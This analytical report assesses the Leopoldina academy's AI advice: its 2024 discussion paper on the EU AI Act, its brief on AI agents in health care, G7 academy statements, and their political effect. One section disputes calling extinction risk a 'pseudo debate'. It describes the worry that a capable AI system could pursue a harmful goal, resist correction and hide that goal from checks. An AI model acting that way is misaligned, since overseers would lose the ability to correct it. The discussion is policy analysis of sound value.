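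Human oversight is weaker in practice. Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits and override or stop them. The high-risk category includes tools that help judges research and apply the law. The authors doubted that anyone in a busy court would check an AI summary of a long criminal file, and asked how much time the court would save if someone did. The Act doesn't resolve this. Its oversight rules also won't apply to such sensitive uses until 2 December 2027, or to AI in regulated products until August 2028. Systems already on the market by those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

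The Omnibus addresses part of the problem of divided responsibility. If a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must hand over documentation, disclose known weaknesses and give technical access. But a provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. The new rules also let the AI Office, the EU's supervisory body, order companies to give it access to certain systems and explain them. A regulator with such access could examine more than the outside testers in the loan example could, but national authorities would normally still supervise a bank's own scoring system.

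Mr Schmidt's best hope under the Act is Article 86. According to the text in RGPD's *Article 86*, people can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of a decision. The right covers many high-risk uses, including credit scoring, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. The bank must provide the explanation because it uses the system. Article 86 has applied since August 2026. The Omnibus did not postpone it, but did postpone the rules that define a high-risk system, so a bank could argue that it has no duty under Article 86 until December 2027.

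Mr Schmidt may not need to wait. Researchers at AlgoSoc point out that the right in the Act only matters where EU data protection law doesn't already provide one. In February 2025 the European Court of Justice ruled on the data protection right in an Austrian case about an automated credit check. It held that the company must tell a person which procedure and principles it actually applied, and suggested that it could show how different personal data would have changed the result. An auditor with access to the model can check such a statement by entering the different data. This answers some of the paper's objection, though it would not reveal every other factor that counted against the applicant.

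The paper's main point about explanations still holds, because neither law prescribes a technical test of whether an explanation is faithful to the model. In its *AI Act* overview, the European Commission acknowledges that it is often impossible to find out why a system made a decision. The technical standards that should help companies comply are also late. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

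Some lawyers think the Act is already too demanding. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticises overregulation and excessive requirements for high-risk systems, and calls the Omnibus changes more cosmetic than real. This criticism and the 2024 paper's can both be right, since a law can burden companies heavily and still miss some of the risks. Overall, the paper's claim is fair about explanations, fairness and dependence on a few models, but too harsh about disclosure and general-purpose models.

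### Is the end of humanity a "pseudo debate"?

Near its start, the paper lists several "pseudo debates" that should not distract people from real and urgent risks, such as discrimination and deception. These debates include the end of humanity through AI, the singularity (the idea of runaway machine progress), the disappearance of the labour market, legal personhood for AI and chatbot consciousness. The paper also says that current systems have no understanding or consciousness and only recombine patterns statistically.

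The second reason does not settle the matter, because people who worry about extreme risks mostly fear that a very capable system could pursue a harmful goal and resist correction, which would not require consciousness. Whether a system can break into a computer network matters more than whether it "understands" the network. The paper also describes current systems, while the warnings are mainly about future ones. Its own findings make the worry harder to dismiss, because if nobody can reliably check why a model acts as it does, it is hard to show that the model has no harmful goals.

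European regulators do not treat loss of control as a distraction. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, lists it among the risks that makers of the most capable models should assess. A defender of the paper could reply that the rules for those models already apply, while the rules against unfair loan and hiring decisions will not apply until the end of 2027. That order does put extreme risks first, but the EU attributed the delay to missing standards and unprepared national authorities. It gave no sign that worry about extreme risks had held up work on present ones.

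## What else has it advised on AI, and has the advice had any effect?

The Leopoldina's *Agentische KI im Gesundheitssystem* (2026), a seven-page policy brief on AI agents in health care, is much more optimistic about AI than the 2024 paper. It calls for Germany to introduce such agents quickly and throughout the health system. It argues that staff shortages, an ageing population and heavy paperwork otherwise threaten the quality of care.

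The academy's focus group on medicine produced the brief. It held an expert discussion in January 2026, finished the text on 29 May and published it in June as number 8 in the series "Leopoldina Fokus". The contributors were eight members of the group and five other experts, including the law professor Dirk Heckmann and researchers in medical AI. Ten of the 13 belong to the academy. The brief lists no outside reviewers.

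The text also doesn't state outright whose position it gives. The academy calls it a product of the focus group, and its main judgements are presented as those of "the authors". It is safest to read it as the view of these 13 people, not as a formal position of the academy.

### AI agents in a hospital

Conventional medical AI responds to an input, such as a scan, with an answer. The paper uses "agentic AI" for systems that also make decisions and sometimes act on them. These systems are usually built on a large language model. The system breaks a user's goal into smaller tasks and carries them out using other software. If something goes wrong, it changes its plan or, in special cases, passes the problem to a member of staff.

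One of the paper's examples is a patient with a suspected heart attack. Conventional AI would recognise the heart attack from the test results and stop there. An agent would also alert the medical team, suggest a treatment that follows the guidelines and monitor the patient. Afterwards it would arrange check-ups and rehabilitation in consultation with the doctor. If the treatment had to change, it would prepare a new plan for the doctor's approval.

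The authors expect agents to take over paperwork, make the analysis of scans and tissue samples more consistent, and help people manage chronic diseases. They also think hospitals could save money without cutting services, but they don't estimate how much.

The paper describes several risks of using AI agents in medicine. A wrong conclusion could seriously harm a patient, and it is unclear who would be responsible. Attackers could feed an agent false data. Doctors could trust agents too much, or lose skills they no longer practise. The paper also identifies a contradiction in expecting agents to make up for missing medical skills while expecting medical staff to answer for the agents' decisions.

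Data protection creates another conflict. Developers need large, representative datasets, or their systems may work best for common diseases and privileged groups, but collecting more data puts patients' privacy at greater risk. The authors write that science cannot resolve this conflict and that politicians must decide. Critics of the academy's Covid-19 papers had asked for this kind of restraint. But the authors then take a side, arguing that Germany currently puts data protection before the protection of health.

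Their main recommendations are:

- to build partnerships between university hospitals, research institutes and companies, along with regional centres for medicine, informatics and data science
- to make agents and specialised medical models a priority of the Hightech-Agenda, the federal government's technology programme
- to reduce dependence on suppliers outside Europe through public investment, independent digital infrastructure and early venture capital
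- to simplify and standardise data protection rules, and have the supervisory authorities advise developers as well as monitor them
- to clarify in law what an agent may access and who answers for its actions, while leaving final medical decisions to people.

The last point is the hardest to put into practice because careful checking uses up the time the system was meant to save, as with AI summaries in court. The paper calls on hospitals to combine efficiency with human responsibility but doesn't explain how. It discusses several EU data laws but not the AI Act, which has its own rules on human oversight.

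The brief's link to the Hightech-Agenda is politically convenient because AI already comes first among the programme's six key technologies, as the academy's president noted in Rockenbach (2025), *Begrüßung und Ansprache der Präsidentin*, her speech at that year's Annual Assembly. The brief therefore proposes a place for medicine within an existing policy. Its regional centres also resemble an earlier proposal by the academy and its partners. After a 2024 summit on research and innovation, they recommended investing in regional networks of universities, institutes and companies, partly because leading AI researchers were moving to technology companies ever earlier in their careers.

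Some contributors could benefit from the advice. Most work at university hospitals, which would be partners in the new projects. Frederick Klauschen co-founded and advises Aignostics, which develops AI for pathology, and Alexander Meyer runs Ascléa, which sells software and AI for health care. The brief discloses both ties. The academy presumably judged under its conflict-of-interest rules that general support for start-ups would not benefit the companies directly enough to exclude either expert.

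### Joint advice to the G7

The Leopoldina has taken a formal position on AI in general in a joint statement with foreign academies. *Artificial Intelligence and Society*, dated 12 April 2024, sets out in 12 points the common position of the science academies of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies that includes Germany. Gerald Haug, then the Leopoldina's president, signed it.

The academies wrote that as AI becomes more capable and poses greater risks to human control, developers will need "formal safety guarantees" before they deploy it. They didn't define the term, which in computer science usually means a mathematical proof that a program stays within certain limits. No developer can provide such a proof for the overall behaviour of a large language model, so the demand would stop the release of the most powerful systems if governments took it literally.

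Six months later, the 2024 discussion paper by three authors called the debate about AI ending humanity a pseudo-debate. The two texts don't strictly contradict each other, because people could lose control of an AI system without dying out. But the G7 text, the one the academy signed, treats the risk as much more serious.

The G7 academies also wanted the same safety rules for open-source and commercial models, and democratic oversight of decisions to release powerful open models. They suggested that governments reward AI that meets unmet needs instead of simply replacing workers. They called for quick action on autonomous weapons and described both a ban and strict regulation, but did not choose between them.

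The 2025 statement, *Advanced Technologies and Data Security*, is narrower. According to the Leopoldina's annual report, the *Jahresbericht 2025*, the academies asked for international rules that allow innovation but limit data misuse, inequality and disinformation. They wanted particular protection for children, older people and people with cognitive impairments. They also proposed a "CERN for AI", named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund together. It could give researchers around the world access to computing power and data. The 2024 statement had already called for intergovernmental research hubs, because the cost of computing keeps many researchers out of the field.

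No further statement on AI followed in 2026. That year's three statements covered brain health, the Arctic and satellites, according to the Leopoldina's *G7 Policy Advice*, and AI appeared only as a tool for brain research.

The academy of the country hosting the G7 summit leads the work each year. Expert groups from the academies draft the texts, and each academy reviews and approves them, as described in Dalhousie University's *RSC president Françoise Baylis joins global science leaders urging G7 action* (2026). The recommendations are probably so general partly because every academy has to agree to them.

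The academies then present the statements to the host country. In 2024 they gave them to Italy's president, Sergio Mattarella, according to the InterAcademy Partnership, a global association of academies. His office is largely ceremonial. On 8 May 2025 they submitted them to the Canadian government, and the "sherpas", the officials who prepare the summit for their leaders, passed them to the other governments (Royal Society of Canada (2025)). The summit began on 15 June, which left little more than five weeks to influence its outcome. In 2026 the academies gave the statements to Emmanuel Macron, who was hosting the summit himself.

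On AI, the academies have tended to follow the politicians. The InterAcademy Partnership's *A comparative analysis of themes across S- and G-Statements* (2024) compared 46 texts by the academies with 76 by G7, G8 and G20 leaders from 2013 to 2023. AI appeared in the leaders' texts first. For example, the G7 leaders adopted a common vision for AI in 2018, and the academies published a statement devoted to AI in 2019. The academies' 2024 statement also refers to principles for advanced AI that the leaders had published in October 2023. The comparison used only published documents, so it does not cover private advice. But the Partnership represents academies and has no obvious reason to understate their influence.

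### Is this fast enough for AI?

The academy devoted its Annual Assembly on 25 and 26 September 2025 to AI. Beforehand, the assembly's two scientific coordinators discussed the academy's speed in the Leopoldina interview *Between the poles of depth of analysis and speed of reaction*. Klaus-Robert Müller, a computer scientist, questioned whether an academy needs to keep up with technology companies, because rushing doesn't improve reflection or fundamental ideas. Thomas Lengauer, a bioinformatician who became a vice-president of the academy that September, saw a tension between depth and speed. The academy had worked faster during the pandemic, but he didn't think AI created the same time pressure.

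The interviewer objected that the EU had almost finished the AI Act when ChatGPT appeared and then had to revise it. Müller compared AI to cybersecurity, where no one can solve the problem permanently and the rules need constant adjustment.

The dates of the academy's own papers suggest that it has sometimes been too slow. The 2024 discussion paper came out almost two years after ChatGPT and a few months after the EU had adopted the AI Act, so the academy could criticise the law but no longer change the original text. Within a year, new research had also made two of the paper's technical claims, about tracing and reproducing a model's answers, out of date.

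Müller's argument works better for the paper's main ideas, such as its warning about unverifiable explanations, which needed careful thought more than speed and still holds. But lawmakers work to deadlines, and even a very good paper is of limited use to them after the vote. The focus group on medicine took only about five months from its expert discussion to a published brief, far less than a full statement takes. Short papers on narrow questions therefore seem the better way to advise on pending laws. If AI rules need constant adjustment, as Müller said, the academy should also update its older papers.

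### Have politicians listened?

There is good evidence that politicians heard the advice in the academy's AI papers, but no good evidence that they cited it or changed a decision because of it.

Rolf-Dieter Jungk, state secretary in the federal research ministry, gave a welcome address at the Annual Assembly. A few days later, on 1 October 2025, Judith Simon discussed trust in generative AI with Ronja Kemmer, a member of the Bundestag for the governing CDU/CSU, and the computer scientist Niki Kilbertus. The discussion was the first in the "Leopoldina Lunchtalk" series of one-hour online debates, and it took up the 2024 paper.

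Simon gave evidence on ChatGPT to the Bundestag's research committee in April 2023, 18 months before the paper, so that cannot have been an effect of the paper. Her appearance also shows that members of parliament can get her expertise without the academy.

In its annual report, the Leopoldina does not link the 2024 paper to any law or government decision. It does note that the coalition agreement of 2025 promised an innovation-friendly implementation of the AI Act. According to the paper, the Act left many dangers uncovered, so this promise hardly suggests that the paper persuaded the government. The paper may have influenced the details of policy, but there is no proof that it did.

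The evidence that the other AI papers had an effect is no stronger. Rockenbach said the G7 statements had fed into preparations for the summits, so they reached officials, but this does not show that the leaders adopted their proposals. The brief on AI agents dates only from June 2026, so it is early to expect results.

The academy may be better able to judge the effect of its advice in future. In November 2025 its Presidium adopted a strategy to 2030 that includes plans to evaluate the results of that advice systematically and monitor political developments more closely.

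### The social media paper

*Social Media and the Mental Health of Children and Adolescents* (Brailovskaia, Buchmann and colleagues, 2025) has received far more political attention, though AI is only a secondary topic in it. The paper applies the precautionary principle, which holds that governments should act on signs of harm even before researchers know the full extent of that harm. AI is relevant because platforms can use it to simulate personal relationships and then exploit users' trust, as Rockenbach explained.

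The paper, by nine authors, recommended that children under 13 have no social media accounts, that the law require parental consent for those aged 13 to 15, and that platforms limit addictive features for everyone under 18. It also recommended digital education in nurseries and schools, and a ban on private smartphones at school up to and including year 10.

The paper came out on 13 August 2025, and the media had mentioned it nearly 2,500 times by the end of the year, according to the Leopoldina. Its authors received invitations from the commission that supervises youth protection in the media and from a meeting of three state education ministers. In November, the education committee of Saxony-Anhalt's parliament held a public hearing on the paper. Most of the experts there supported its proposals for digital education and safer platform design, but the proposed smartphone ban drew criticism.

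The Deutsches Jugendinstitut (2025), a research institute on children and families, also cited the paper in a statement on a motion in Thuringia's parliament, calling it an excellent basis for discussing political options. A few months later, it used the paper's definition of social media in evidence to the parliament of Schleswig-Holstein (Deutsches Jugendinstitut (2026)). There it shortened the paper's name to "Leopoldina", although a discussion paper represents only its authors' views. The academy itself blurred this distinction when it declared the recommendations as one of its own lobbying projects, according to the Lobbyregister's *Handlungsempfehlungen für die Nutzung Sozialer Medien durch Kinder und Jugendliche* (2025).

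The paper probably attracted so much attention because it gave exact ages and addressed a question that parents, schools and politicians were already debating. The 2024 paper on generative AI was much less specific.

It is harder to tell whether the social media paper changed a decision. In December 2025 its co-author Indra Spiecker genannt Döhmann discussed it publicly with Jasmina Hostert, youth policy spokeswoman for the Social Democrats (SPD) in the Bundestag. Yet in February 2026 the SPD parliamentary group called for a social media ban up to the age of 14, while the CDU was considering a minimum age of 16, according to the Science Media Center's *Regulierung sozialer Medien*. In March the federal family minister, Karin Prien, urged the Bundestag to build on the work of the government's own expert commission (Prien 2026, *Rede der Bundesministerin für Bildung, Familie, Senioren, Frauen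 und Jugend*).

On 24 June that commission proposed an EU-wide ban for children under 13 and stronger duties for platforms (Köver, *Expert\*innen-Kommission schlägt Alternativen zum Social-Media-Verbot vor*, 2026). Prien then supported a legal minimum age of 13 for having one's own account (Rhein-Zeitung, *Social Media*, 2026). The SPD group backed her call for an age limit, to be pursued at European level (Hostert, Schätzl and colleagues, *Kinder- und Jugendschutz in der digitalen Welt stärken*, 2026).

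Prien's limit matches the one in the paper, but most large platforms already set 13 as the minimum age in their terms of use, so the commission could easily have arrived at the same number without the academy. The paper may well have made the proposal more credible, but the matching limit is weak evidence that the paper changed the minister's mind.
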